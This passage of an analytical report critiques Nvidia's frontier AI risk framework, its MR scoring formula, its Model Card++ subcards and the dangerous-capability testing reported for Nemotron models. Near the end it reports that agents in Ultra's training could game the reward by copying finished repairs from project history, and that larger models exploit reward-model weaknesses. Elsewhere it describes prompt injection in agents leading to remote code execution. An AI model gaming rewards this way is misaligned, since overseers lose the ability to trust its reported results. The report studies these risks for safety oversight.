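Engineers can use the formula to compare different safeguards. If they make the worst hazard develop gradually, perhaps by having a person approve every action, the score falls to 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 2) = 40. If they instead reduce its frequency from high to low, the score falls to 2 × 4 × 4 = 32, so that would be the better choice if they could make only one change. Doing both lowers the score to 20.

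### What the formula leaves out

Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment defines severity by how long the harm lasts and how quickly it arrives, not by how many people it affects or how badly. A fault that kills one person and an attack that kills a million both cause permanent harm, so they get the same score if they are equally sudden, likely and hard to predict. The closest measure of extent is the value "localised", but it counts towards predictability and can't distinguish one death from a million.

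This method can give very different hazards the same score. A catastrophe that is very unlikely, permanent, instantaneous, latent and random scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A nuisance that happens often, comes and goes, develops rapidly, is hard to detect and occurs uniformly scores 4 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 16. Any hazard with a very low probability can score at most 16, a quarter of the maximum, however many people it would kill. This limit applies to many of the hazards that frontier frameworks exist to address.

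The formula gives rare events much more weight than their probability alone would justify. If the nuisance happens every week and the catastrophe once in a century, the nuisance is about 5,200 times as frequent, but its frequency score is only four times as high. Whether rare events get enough weight depends on how much worse they are than common ones, which the formula doesn't include.

Simkin and colleagues say that the exact score of a single risk isn't very informative, and that the scores are meant for comparing models and types of risk. This is a reasonable use for a rough scale, but it doesn't help with the ties, because giving a nuisance and a catastrophe the same score is a mistake in the comparison. The formula seems much better suited to ordinary product faults, where one failure usually does limited harm and the main questions are how often it happens and whether anyone notices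 in time.

The published document also doesn't set a score above which a product can't ship. Simkin and colleagues write that the MR score corresponds to a maximum permissible harm, but they don't give the maximum for any level. Even if outsiders knew that a model had a remaining risk of 40, they couldn't tell what Nvidia's rules required next.

### The disinformation example

The framework includes one worked example, in a table that Simkin and colleagues label a template. The hazard is disinformation that a user obtains with an adversarial prompt, and its initial risk score is 49. Three safeguards reduce the score to 5. Blocking toxic prompts makes the hazard less frequent, limiting the rate of requests slows its onset, and a hidden watermark makes the output easier to detect.

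The formula can't produce 49. The nearest possible scores on either side are 48 and 64. The table is a template, so the number may be a placeholder, and it doesn't show that Nvidia's engineers score real products wrongly. It does suggest that nobody checked the only published example against the formula.

Starting from 48, the three safeguards can bring the score down to 5. For an intermittent, instantaneous hazard, for example:

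- before: 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 48
- after: 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 5

But with these safeguards, the remaining risk can fall to 5 only if the frequency drops from "high" to "very low", so the example assumes that the prompt filter stops nearly every attempt. If the filter did nothing and the other two safeguards worked as above, the remaining risk would be 4 × 2 × 2.5 = 20.

Someone who wants to produce disinformation with an open-weight model can run it without the filter or the limit on requests, and can probably leave out the watermark if separate software adds it. The score then returns to 48. The remaining risk of 5 applies to a model on Nvidia's servers, and Nvidia would need to calculate the risk separately for a downloadable version of the same model.

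### Which score Nemotron 3 Ultra would get

In Ultra's model card, NVIDIA (2026) describes it as a "frontier-scale general purpose reasoning and chat model" for developers who build agents, chatbots and other applications. Ultra isn't meant for a particular industry, so it gets a 1 for intended use.

The model should get a 5 for capabilities. Nvidia could argue for a 4, "a wide variety of distinct capabilities", by pointing to the trained skills listed in the model card: mathematics, code, science, following instructions, using tools, conversation and structured output. But a model can also have abilities its developer never aimed for. Simkin and colleagues evidently agree, because they suggest adapting a benchmark to look for capabilities beyond those a model is "intended or trained to have".

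Ultra's autonomy rating is 1 if it is rated as a model that answers requests, but could be anything up to 5 if it is rated as the core of an agent, which is its intended use. NVIDIA says it trained Ultra specifically to work with five agent programs, including OpenHands and OpenCode, and developers can run such agents without approving each step.

On the most natural reading, Ultra is MR5 and would need a detailed risk assessment and the independent committee's approval. If Nvidia classed it as MR4, it would still need the detailed assessment, but the business-unit leader could approve it.

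The same reasoning puts Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has about a twentieth of Ultra's parameters, in MR5, and would put a model better than Claude Fable 5.2 there too. The scale measures how broad and undefined a model's capabilities are, not how strong they are. Once Nvidia has put every general-purpose language model in the top category, the committee can't use the score to decide which of them deserve a closer look.

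### Nvidia's definition of a frontier model

Simkin and colleagues write that "frontier AI models are not currently under development at NVIDIA". This claim is easy to make under their definition, which counts a model as frontier only if it is general-purpose, can handle many kinds of task nobody specified in advance, and "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence".

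The Seoul commitments, which Nvidia's framework is supposed to implement, cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. Nvidia's framework drops "match", so a new model that only equals the world's best would fall under the Seoul pledge but wouldn't count as a frontier model under the framework. The White House commitments of September 2023 are broader still, covering models that beat Nvidia's own previous best.

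Taken literally, Nvidia's definition excludes most of what people call frontier models. By the Intelligence Index scores of November 2026, a new model at the level of GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon wouldn't qualify, because Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than both. The definition is also hard to apply during design, when Nvidia makes its preliminary assessment, because Nvidia can't yet know whether the finished model will beat all others. Competitors may release better models before training ends.

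Nvidia uses the word "frontier" much more freely elsewhere, calling Ultra "frontier-scale". SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia expands open AI model portfolio and enlists partners for frontier development* (2026) reports that the company launched a global collaboration in March 2026 to build the next generation of frontier systems. According to Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents*, the partners are developing "an open frontier model" that will be the foundation for Nemotron 4.

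These statements don't strictly contradict the framework, because it dates from August 2025, before the collaboration, and "open frontier model" may only mean one of the best open models. Nvidia's special measures for frontier models, such as stress tests for extreme scenarios and restricted access to the weights, apply to models that meet the framework's definition. Ultra would have to go before the committee as an MR5 model, but it would not trigger any of these measures. Nvidia also says it is committed to comprehensive testing of its models for systemic risks before public deployment, and it does not explicitly limit this commitment to frontier models.

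### The four frontier hazards and the tests for them

The framework names four hazards that frontier models may present:

- cyber offence, such as finding or exploiting vulnerabilities
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- persuasion and manipulation, including disinformation and influence operations
- discrimination at scale

Other developers usually include some form of autonomy among the risks they cover. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus on weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. METR counts automated AI research among the three most common threats in the twelve frameworks. Nvidia considers autonomy in the MR score, but as a property of the product rather than a danger to test the model for. This omission is notable because Nvidia's main language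 models are for agents.

Simkin and colleagues suggest several existing benchmarks. Grouped by hazard, they are:

| Hazard | Suggested tests |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | MBPP, a programming test, adapted to look for malicious code |
| Weapons | WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge; MoleculeNet, adapted to see whether a model can generate toxic compounds |
| Manipulation | TruthfulQA, FEVER and GLUE |
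| Discrimination | BBQ and BOLD |

The tests for manipulation are a poor fit. TruthfulQA and FEVER test whether statements are true, but even a perfectly accurate model can be very good at persuading people. GLUE includes exercises such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, which have little to do with accuracy or persuasion. WMDP is closer to its hazard, but Simkin and colleagues themselves call it a proxy. It measures a model's knowledge, not whether the model can guide someone through making a weapon.

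Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment acknowledges that few public benchmarks target frontier risks directly and that developers may have to repurpose others. But better tests already existed for cyberattacks. METR lists Cybench, eyeballvul and a set of challenges from Google DeepMind, all open source, and Nvidia's framework mentions none of them.

In addition to benchmarks, Nvidia uses red teaming and runs its vulnerability scanner, garak, as a "highest-priority assessment" before release. Engineers can run quick tests at 50% confidence during development to see the general trend, then repeat them at 95–99% confidence for the figures in the model card. Higher confidence doesn't help if a test measures the wrong thing, however. Red teaming for harmful outputs mostly tests whether a model will misbehave, not how much it could help someone who had trained away its refusals.

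Under its framework, as METR quotes it, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses. Fine-tuning is one of the methods mentioned for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. Nvidia routinely releases weights but has no such provision.

### Safeguards, weights and pausing

The framework groups possible safeguards by which factor in the formula they improve. Engineering teams choose which ones to use, because Nvidia considers it infeasible to prescribe particular controls for so many different products. The last column below shows what happens to each group of safeguards when anyone can download the model.

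| Factor | Suggested safeguards | Effect on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Guardrails, filtering of training data | Users can leave out guardrails; filtered data shapes the weights themselves |
| Detectability | Repeated testing, hidden watermarks | Tests inform users; watermarks depend on how users run the model |
| Predictability | Licence terms, limits on inputs, tool use and long tasks | Terms remain, but Nvidia can't see breaches; users can lift technical limits |
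| Duration | Incident reporting, safety drills, withdrawal of the model | Nvidia can warn users but can't recall copies |
| Speed of onset | Human approval, identity checks, request limits, gradual release | Users decide on approval; gradual release works only before publication |

Most of this list assumes that Nvidia controls access, and some of it conflicts with Nemotron's purpose. To make a model more predictable, Simkin and colleagues suggest restricting its ability to set itself new goals, carry out long tasks, call functions and browse the web. Nvidia says it explicitly trains Nemotron to call tools, delegate to other agents and work over long periods. The restrictions are optional, so Nvidia isn't breaking a rule, but a team building agents is unlikely to choose them.

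If a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, Nvidia promises to initially limit access to its weights to essential staff, under rigorous security. The company will also restrict fine-tuning in NeMo Customizer, its tool for adapting models, so that customers can't easily train on dangerous data or remove refusals. Neither measure would do much after an open release. Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment doesn't say what the company would have to establish before lifting the restriction on access.

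Nvidia's framework addresses pausing in one general sentence about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Nvidia also says that separate risk-management teams have the authority to intervene in development schedules and product launches. These teams could apparently delay a model, but Nvidia hasn't published any conditions under which they must. Meta's framework, as METR quotes it, is more specific. Meta will not release a model that significantly helps someone towards a catastrophic attack, and it will stop development if the model would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Microsoft will pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce.

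In March 2025, METR found only three of its nine elements in Nvidia's framework. By December it found five, having added accountability and conditions for halting development. Nvidia may have added the relevant passages in between, or METR may have read the document more generously. For the halting element, METR quotes only the sentence about pausing.

Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment doesn't set capability thresholds. It describes the cyber hazard as "risks from using AI for discovering or exploiting system vulnerabilities", without specifying how capable a model must be to pose that hazard. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity, by comparison, includes a model that automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Evaluators can assess a model against that threshold, even if they disagree about whether the model has reached it.

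### The case for judging models by their use

Nvidia has better reasons for its different approach than the gaps might suggest. It makes a huge range of products, and a bioweapons threshold would be useless for most of them. A program that fails to detect a surgical instrument can kill a patient even if it has no dangerous capabilities, and the framework gives it more scrutiny than the same program used in a shop. Simkin and colleagues argue that rigid rules would be impractical across so many industries, and that matching oversight to risk lets innovation continue. They also want to interview engineers, who may notice early signs of trouble that tests miss.

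Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment rejects computing power as a measure of risk for similar reasons. It accepts that its own three criteria aren't entirely reliable but considers them a better proxy. Nvidia's models support this view to some extent, since Super VL scores slightly higher than the much larger Ultra.

The argument for assessing risk by use works when Nvidia knows what a product is for. It is much weaker for a general-purpose model with public weights, because there is no specific use to assess and no way to enforce one. Rejecting compute thresholds also does not justify rejecting capability thresholds, since compute is meant to be a proxy for capability.

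A proportionate approach can also have thresholds, as two smaller developers show. G42 starts with inexpensive benchmarks. If its model scores lower than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below a dangerous level, G42 presumes that its own model is below that level too. If the benchmarks can't rule out a danger, G42 runs in-depth tests. Magic, which develops coding models, set a score of 50% on a programming benchmark as the trigger for a full programme of dangerous-capability evaluations. Rules like these cost a company little while its models are weak. Nvidia could use G42's rule for most Nemotron models, provided it compared them with a model whose evaluators had taken open weights into account.

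Amazon goes further for its own models. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* describes automated tests and studies of how much the model helps people, which Amazon compared with the thresholds in its framework. The company also gave prompts and answers to outside assessors, including METR, and asked them to judge whether the model was safe to release. Under Nvidia's framework, a business-unit leader or an internal committee makes the final judgement.

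### Revisions and California's SB 53

Simkin and colleagues say that Nvidia will review and update the framework regularly. As of early December 2026, the company doesn't appear to have published a new version since the August 2025 one, which predates every Nemotron 3 model. It also doesn't appear to have published a separate framework for California's SB 53, and it probably doesn't have to as long as its models stay below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. That threshold could change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

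If Nvidia did come under SB 53, its current framework would probably not be enough. The law requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and how it uses third parties to assess the risks. Nvidia's framework has no such thresholds and no role for outside assessors. The law also defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nvidia's formula couldn't identify such a risk because it doesn't include the number of victims or the cost of the damage.

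## The trustworthy-AI principles and the Model Card++ format

Under the Frontier AI Risk Assessment, Nvidia's engineers put their final test figures in the model card, so outsiders would naturally look for them there. But the card format is five years older than the framework. The card's four subcards, on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security, match the four principles of Nvidia's trustworthy-AI programme.

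### The four principles

As of July 2026, NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI* lists these principles:

- Privacy: AI should "comply with privacy laws and regulations" and should also "meet societal norms for personal data and information privacy".
- Safety and security: AI systems should "perform as intended and avoid unintended harm and malicious threats".
- Transparency: Nvidia wants to "make AI technology understandable to people" and to explain in non-technical language how a system reached its output.
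- Nondiscrimination: Nvidia aims to "minimize bias in our AI systems" and to "give all groups an equal opportunity to benefit from AI".

Nvidia says its approach is in line with the White House commitments, but its trustworthy-AI principles don't mention dangerous capabilities. The closest phrase, "malicious threats", could include someone using a model to plan a cyberattack, though it more naturally reads as referring to attacks on the AI system itself. The transparency principle is surprisingly demanding, because nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model arrived at a particular answer, even in technical language.

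Nikki Pope, an in-house lawyer, leads the programme and advises the teams that build AI systems, according to NVIDIA's undated profile, *Nikki Pope*. The profile doesn't mention any power to block a release.

In *What Is Trustworthy AI?*, an older post on Nvidia's blog, Pope links each principle to products. For privacy, Nvidia offers federated learning, which lets hospitals train a shared model without handing over patient records. For safety, developers can use guardrails to keep a chatbot to permitted subjects. For nondiscrimination, they can fill gaps in a training set with synthetic data, such as driving scenes in extreme weather. Offering these tools to developers doesn't oblige Nvidia's own teams to use them, though Pope, whose title on the blog is head of AI and Legal Ethics, works with product teams to integrate the principles into their models.

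An engineering requirement has to be specific enough for a product to fail it. Nvidia comes closest to explaining how it turns principles into requirements with the V-model of staged testing in its risk framework. In a model card for Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia describes such testing as essential for complying with "safety and ethical standards before deployment". For nondiscrimination, a team might start with a rule that no group's accuracy on a bias test can be more than three percentage points below average. It would test each version of the model, retrain any that failed and put the final scores in the card. Nvidia does not appear to have published a rule like this for any Nemotron model, so outsiders can read the principle and the finished card but not the requirement that should connect them.

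### From the model card to Model Card++

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard for documenting models in a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. According to Nvidia's *Enhancing AI Transparency and Ethical Considerations with Model Card++*, they wanted developers to disclose who built a model, what people should and shouldn't use it for, what data went into it, what its limitations are and how well it performs for different demographic groups. Nvidia illustrates the need for such disclosure with a 2019 study that found Facebook's algorithms delivered ads in a discriminatory way even when the targeting settings were neutral.

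Nvidia developed Model Card++ in 2020. It keeps the usual overview and adds the four subcards and the "++ Promise", a statement about how Nvidia develops models. The subcards are specific to each model, so they can help a reader distinguish a well-tested model from a poorly tested one, but the Promise can't because every Model Card++ includes it.

To design its model cards, Nvidia reviewed other organisations' cards, asked its engineers what information they could consistently provide, and worked with a consultant on algorithmic bias. Nvidia writes that this work showed the importance of disclosing the demographic make-up of datasets and how models perform for different demographic groups.

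Nvidia also surveyed developers, including some who used its models. Of the respondents, 90% considered model cards important and 70% would recommend them as they were, but Nvidia doesn't say how many people responded. Performance and licensing mattered most to them, followed by ethical considerations. They wanted more information about training data, bias, safety and security. Nvidia also intends its cards for policymakers, students and the people a model affects, but it reports only developers' views.

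### The bias subcard of Nemotron 3 Super

Nemotron 3 Super is a good example because its subcards are among the fullest for any Nemotron model. The table sorts the answers in the bias subcard of NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-BF16* into measured results, process answers and boilerplate. Measured results come from Nvidia's tests of the model or its data, process answers describe what Nvidia did, and boilerplate would fit other models equally well.

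| Field | Nvidia's answer | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Participation by adversely affected groups in design and testing | None | Process |
| Bias metric | Accuracy on BBQ in ambiguous contexts, with no score | Process |
| Characteristic with the greatest difference in performance | High variance at a high temperature | Boilerplate |
| Feature with the worst performance | Physical appearance | Measured result |
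| Measures against unwanted bias | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to handle data from "diverse age demographics" | Process |
| Handling of bias in internal data | Much of the data is synthetic; staff curated the prompts | Process |
| Tools for finding imbalances | BBQ | Process |
| Tools for finding imbalances (repeated) | Share of samples that mention age, gender or ethnicity | Measured result |
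| Unwanted bias testing | English only | Process |

BBQ is a set of questions about people from different social groups. In an ambiguous context, the text doesn't contain the answer. For example, the text might describe an old man and a young man visiting a shop, and the question might be which of them forgot to pay. The right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the old man may be relying on a stereotype. Accuracy is the share of such questions that the model gets right. It doesn't measure whether the wrong answers follow stereotypes or go against them, and a model that answered "unknown" to everything would get a perfect score.

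The answer "physical appearance" means little without a score. Super might get 98% of those questions right and 99% of the others, or it might get 60% and 95%. The answer about temperature is worse, because temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is, whereas the question is about characteristics that affect performance.

The data measurements come from samples of 3,000 items per dataset. In the sample of Nvidia's financial data, which is taken from company filings, only 27 items (0.9%) mention gender. This shows that such mentions are rare, but 27 items are too few to conclude much about how the data portrays men and women. Nvidia recommends bias audits and fine-tuning with balanced data. In the card for an earlier model, Nvidia calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility" and asks developers to make sure the model suits their industry and use. That is partly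 fair, since a bank knows more than Nvidia about how it will use the model. But Nvidia could easily share its own BBQ scores with the bank as a starting point.

### The explainability subcard

Most of the explainability subcard consists of basic facts. Nvidia lists the model's task (text generation, reasoning and chat), its output (text), its licence and its performance metrics (accuracy and two measures of speed, without figures). Nvidia also says the model met its quality standards, but doesn't specify them.

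Nvidia explains that Super predicts the next word or token using self-attention layers. That description fits most language models and omits Super's Mamba-2 layers, which process long texts with less computation and which the subcard lists under the model type. Nvidia describes the intended users as people who work with conversational AI and "image content", but Super handles only text, so somebody probably copied the answer from another card.

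Another question is which tools Nvidia used to identify synthetic data and ensure that data is authentic. Nvidia names a filter it trained on content-safety examples. Such a filter can help remove harmful text, but that isn't the same as determining whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

In one field, Nvidia lists nine characteristics for which it has tested the model "to deliver comparable outcomes": age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, ethnicity, socioeconomic status, sexual orientation and religion. BBQ covers the same nine, so it is probably the test Nvidia used. According to the bias subcard, outcomes were worst for physical appearance, so readers need to know how large a gap Nvidia still considers "comparable".

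The section on known risks is the most useful part. Nvidia warns that untrusted input can weaken Super's safety training, including through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. If an agent lacks effective security controls, the attacker could then run programs on the user's computer, which is known as remote code execution. Nvidia also warns that someone could exploit the model to reach information beyond its permissions. The subcard includes no estimate of how often such attacks succeed, but a developer can act on the warning by limiting what the agent may do.

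### The privacy subcard

| Question | Nvidia's answer for Super | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone generate or reverse-engineer personal data from the model? | No | Assertion without a test result |
| Did Nvidia use personal data to create it? | No | Assertion |
| Did people consent? | Not applicable | Follows from the previous answer |
| How did Nvidia handle personal data in training data? | Prompts for synthetic data contained none | Process |
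| When does Nvidia review the dataset? | Before release | Process |
| Does Nvidia know where all datasets came from? | Yes | Assertion |
| Does data labelling comply with privacy law? | Yes | Assertion |
| Can people have their data corrected or removed? | No, not possible with externally sourced data | Process |
| Did Nvidia follow its copyright policy? | True | Boilerplate |
| Did scans find no personal information? | True, followed by possible findings | Measured result |
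| Which languages did privacy testing cover? | English only | Process |

The second answer is hard to believe if "personal data" has its usual legal meaning. Nvidia names Common Crawl, CC-News and Wikimedia among the datasets it scanned, and their web pages, news stories and encyclopedia text are full of facts about named people. Nvidia may mean only contact details and similar identifiers. Even then, it is odd that Nvidia says it can't carry out requests to correct or remove personal data, since a dataset without any would have nothing to correct or remove.

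Nvidia's answer about scans contradicts itself. It marks as "True" a statement that scans detected no personally identifiable information, then reports that Microsoft's detection tool Presidio flagged possible email addresses and phone numbers. Nvidia says it removed the verified cases, but it isn't clear whether it did so across whole datasets or only in the 3,000-item samples.

The sample size matters more for personal data than it did for bias. If Nvidia checked 3,000 random documents and found no personal data in any of them, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about one document in 1,000 contained some. In a dataset of a billion documents, up to about a million could still contain personal data. Scanning the training data also doesn't measure whether the finished model will repeat someone's phone number, which Nvidia would need to test by prompting the model.

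### How the subcards changed from 2025 to 2026

The next table compares four releases. The December 2025 answers come from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* and its accompanying privacy subcard.

| Item | Nano, December 2025 | Super, March 2026 | Ultra, June 2026 | 3.5 Lightning, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation by affected groups | None | None | None | None |
| BBQ score | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
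| Worst feature | Age | Physical appearance | No such field | No such field |
| Measures against bias | None | Training aimed at age | Same text | Same text |
| Language limit on bias testing | Not stated | English only | English only | English only |
| Privacy | Questions and answers | Questions and answers, with more on scans | General statement | General statement |

The bias subcards have become longer but only slightly more informative. For Ultra, NVIDIA describes more datasets, reports that about 12% of samples across the broader assessment mention gender, and now specifies that its bias testing covered only English. But the field for the worst-performing feature, which contained the only result about the model itself, is gone.

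Nano did worst on age, and Nvidia had taken no measures against bias. For Super, Nvidia described training aimed at age, and the model did worst on physical appearance. The training may have improved results on age, or those results may have stayed the same while results on physical appearance got worse. BBQ scores for the two models would show which happened. Nvidia repeats the text about age in Ultra's subcard and again for Lightning, without disclosing how either model did on age.

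Ultra's privacy subcard changed the most. NVIDIA replaced the questions and answers with three short paragraphs, in which it acknowledges that the training data "may contain images, audio-video, and text relating to people". It previously claimed that nobody could extract personal data from the model, but now says only that it uses filters and other measures to help prevent this. The new statements are vaguer than the old answers but much more believable. They omit the information about consent, the origin of datasets and requests for removal. NVIDIA uses the same paragraphs for Lightning, changing only the model's name.

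The explainability subcards for Super and Ultra improve on the one for the earlier Nemotron Nano 12B v2 in one respect. They list the nine characteristics in response to the question about comparable outcomes, which Nvidia answered "Not Applicable" for Nano 12B v2. But Nvidia also warned plainly that Nano 12B v2 was weak against attacks on its alignment, while for Ultra it prefaces a warning about the same kind of weakness by noting how well the model follows instructions. For Ultra, Nvidia also omits some of the risks it listed for Super, including toxic language in the training data and access to information beyond the model's permissions. The permissions risk probably still applies, since Ultra is larger than Super and built for more complex agents.

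The cards have improved over a longer period. A draft bias subcard for an older model, *Llama-3_1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B-v1*, has only two fields, both answered "None". Nvidia also publishes some information outside the cards, such as a summary of the training content for Nemotron Nano v2 12B VL that names an authorised representative in Germany, apparently to comply with the EU AI Act.

### The Model Card Generator

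Writing cards by hand is slow, and NVIDIA says that the information is often out of date by the time a model ships. Its Model Card Generator drafts them automatically, in three stages:

1. Ingestion. The user supplies a link or a file, and the software splits the contents into chunks of documentation, configuration and code.
2. Extraction. For each field, retrieval models find the most relevant chunks and rank them. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reads those passages and fills in the field according to Nvidia's template and style guides. The software checks the answers, then produces the four subcards from the same material.
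3. Rendering. The software turns the structured answers into a readable card, which a person can edit before publishing it.

The output also complies with CycloneDX, a standard machine-readable format for listing what a software product contains, so a company could load the cards into its own inventory and search them. Oracle has integrated the generator into its cloud service, using an Nvidia model instead of GPT-OSS-120B for the main extraction.

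Nvidia tested the generator on public repositories. Completion is the share of all fields it filled with meaningful content, and accuracy is the share of filled fields that were correct.

| Model documented | Time | Completion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 56 seconds | 97% | 92% |
| Cosmos Reason 2 | 86 seconds | 94% | 82% |
| Parakeet (speech) | 65 seconds | 92% | 87% |
| Proteina (proteins) | 52 seconds | 94% | 82% |
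| Models from other developers | About 80 seconds | About 89% | About 80% |

Nvidia claims that the generator takes under a minute for most repositories, but only two of its own four models finished that quickly, and the other developers' models took longer on average. Nvidia also gives an overall accuracy of 76%, which is lower than every row in the table, so it must include results that the table leaves out. The table covers only the overview part of the card, so the generator may have done worse on the subcards.

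With an overall completion rate of 91% and an accuracy of 76%, the generator fills about 69 of every 100 fields correctly and 22 incorrectly, and leaves 9 blank. Nvidia emphasises that the generator marks missing information as "not found" rather than guessing. This is useful, but a reviewer still has to find the 22 wrong answers, which look just like the correct ones.

Nvidia also removed all documentation from five repositories, leaving only code and other files. Completion fell to 61% and accuracy to 28%. The two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, because the 76% covers completed fields and the 28% covers fields whose answers Nvidia could verify. If blanks count as wrong in the 28%, and the generator filled 61% of the verifiable fields, it was right in a little under half of the fields it filled.

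Code and configuration files can reveal a model's architecture, number of layers, maximum input length and software requirements. The documentation usually gives the licence and intended uses. A benchmark score is available only if somebody ran the benchmark and recorded the result, so a model that has not been tested on BBQ has no accuracy score for its questions about disability. Similarly, a repository can reveal whether the model recites personal data only if someone has tried to make it do so.

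Nvidia scored the generator's answers against the source documentation, so "accuracy" measures whether it copied the documentation correctly, not whether the documentation was true. If a developer wrongly stated that a dataset contained no personal data, the generator could repeat the mistake and still be scored as accurate. The generator can still improve the evidence if teams respond to a "not found" by running the missing test, but it would weaken the evidence if they just filled the gap with a standard sentence.

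### Short cards and long system cards

Nvidia has good reasons to prefer a short standard card. It releases models for speech, proteins, robots and other uses, and a hundred-page report on each would take a lot of work to write and have few readers. A hospital choosing between speech models mainly needs to know their licences, languages and limitations, which are easier to find when every card lists them in the same place. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that working out whether a model's output will be biased depends in large part on knowing the details of its training data.

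A standard form also makes omissions easier to notice. Anyone who compares the cards for Super and Ultra can see that Nvidia dropped the worst-feature field, but readers could easily miss a similar omission in a long report.

Model cards can be compared only if their questions stay the same, and Nvidia's don't always. The *Privacy Subcard* for another Nvidia model has a "Yes" answer on personal data and a question about whether people can have their data deleted, while Ultra's has no questions. Common standards might help. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), published through the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in July, contains a first draft of templates for this purpose.

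The short format doesn't excuse the gaps in the bias subcards. Nine BBQ scores, one for each characteristic, would take up less space than the current paragraph about Nvidia's datasets. If Nvidia hasn't measured something, it can say so briefly, as it does in the bias subcard for its document reader, Nemotron-Parse 2.0.

Dangerous capabilities need a longer report. A line in a card reading "biological weapons: tested" would be almost useless, because readers need to know how the testers elicited the model's abilities and what result would have stopped the release. Long system cards are hard to compare, and the developer still decides what goes in, but they give outside experts enough detail to find a flaw in a test.

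Nvidia could publish a short card for every model and a long report for those with an MR score of 4 or 5. Its framework requires a detailed risk assessment for those models, so if Nvidia follows its own rules, much of the material for the long reports should already exist.

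## What Nemotron releases disclose about dangerous-capability testing

Alongside its short model cards, Nvidia publishes long technical reports on its main language models, including *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026). Nvidia describes the training in unusual detail, including two points at which Ultra's training became unstable, and gives dozens of benchmark scores. None of the benchmarks in the main evaluation suites tests whether a model could materially help someone with a biological or chemical weapon or a cyberattack, or could act autonomously in dangerous ways.

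Content-safety tests are easier to find. In its card for Nemotron-4 340B Instruct, a large model from June 2024, Nvidia listed three kinds of safety check: its vulnerability scanner garak, its AEGIS content-safety tests and human red teaming. Nvidia lists garak and AEGIS again in the safety subcard for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a smaller model that handles text, images and video, but gives no scores for either.

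### The disclosures by release

The table covers the main evaluation suites in the two technical reports and the safety subcard for Nano Omni. For Lightning, it covers the suite for the base model, before post-training. "Not found" means the suite or subcard contains no such test. Nvidia may still have run one privately or described it elsewhere.

| Release | Biological and chemical uplift | Cyber capability | Autonomy or AI research | Deception | Outside testers | Content-safety results | Scanner results |
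|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Not found | Not found | No danger test; ordinary software repair 70.7% | Cheating in training mentioned, no numbers | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Four kinds of test mentioned; pass mark of 95%, no scores | garak mentioned, no numbers |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Not found | Not found | No danger test; ordinary software repair 71.1% | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
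| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (base) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The software scores come from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real bugs in existing programs. They are relevant to autonomy because the agent works over many steps without help, but the tasks are harmless and the scores don't show whether the agent would exceed its permissions given the chance.

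The entry on cheating concerns Ultra's training. Nvidia rewarded software agents when their repairs passed hidden tests, and an agent could have earned the reward by copying the finished repair from the project's later history. Nvidia deleted that history and blocked the agent from downloading it from GitHub. It also acknowledges that larger models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, a second model that scores their answers during training, and that "substantial failure cases still remain". The disclosure is candid and useful, since a model that learns to look successful could plausibly become deceptive. But Nvidia doesn't report how often Ultra cheated, or whether it would lie about it.

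Ultra's "non-hallucination" score of 78.7 on the AA-Omniscience benchmark reflects how well it avoids giving wrong answers when it doesn't know the right one. The score doesn't show whether a model is honest, because a deceptive model that knows the truth and states something else could still get an excellent score.

### Ordinary benchmarks as a substitute

Some of the benchmarks measure skills that a dangerous task would need. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, Ultra scores 87.0% and 3.5 Super scores 89.5%. But the questions have short answers that can be marked, while someone trying to grow a pathogen mostly needs help working out why the last attempt failed. A high GPQA score is therefore a good reason to test for biological uplift, but it can't replace that test.

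The position is similar for AI research. Nvidia trained Ultra on about 100,000 examples of writing, repairing and speeding up code for its GPUs, which is part of developing AI models. The evaluation suite doesn't test whether Ultra could carry out an AI research project on its own. Nvidia reports that 3.5 Super scored 15.1% on complete problems in SciCode, a test of programming for scientific research, which is some evidence that long research tasks are still hard for the model.

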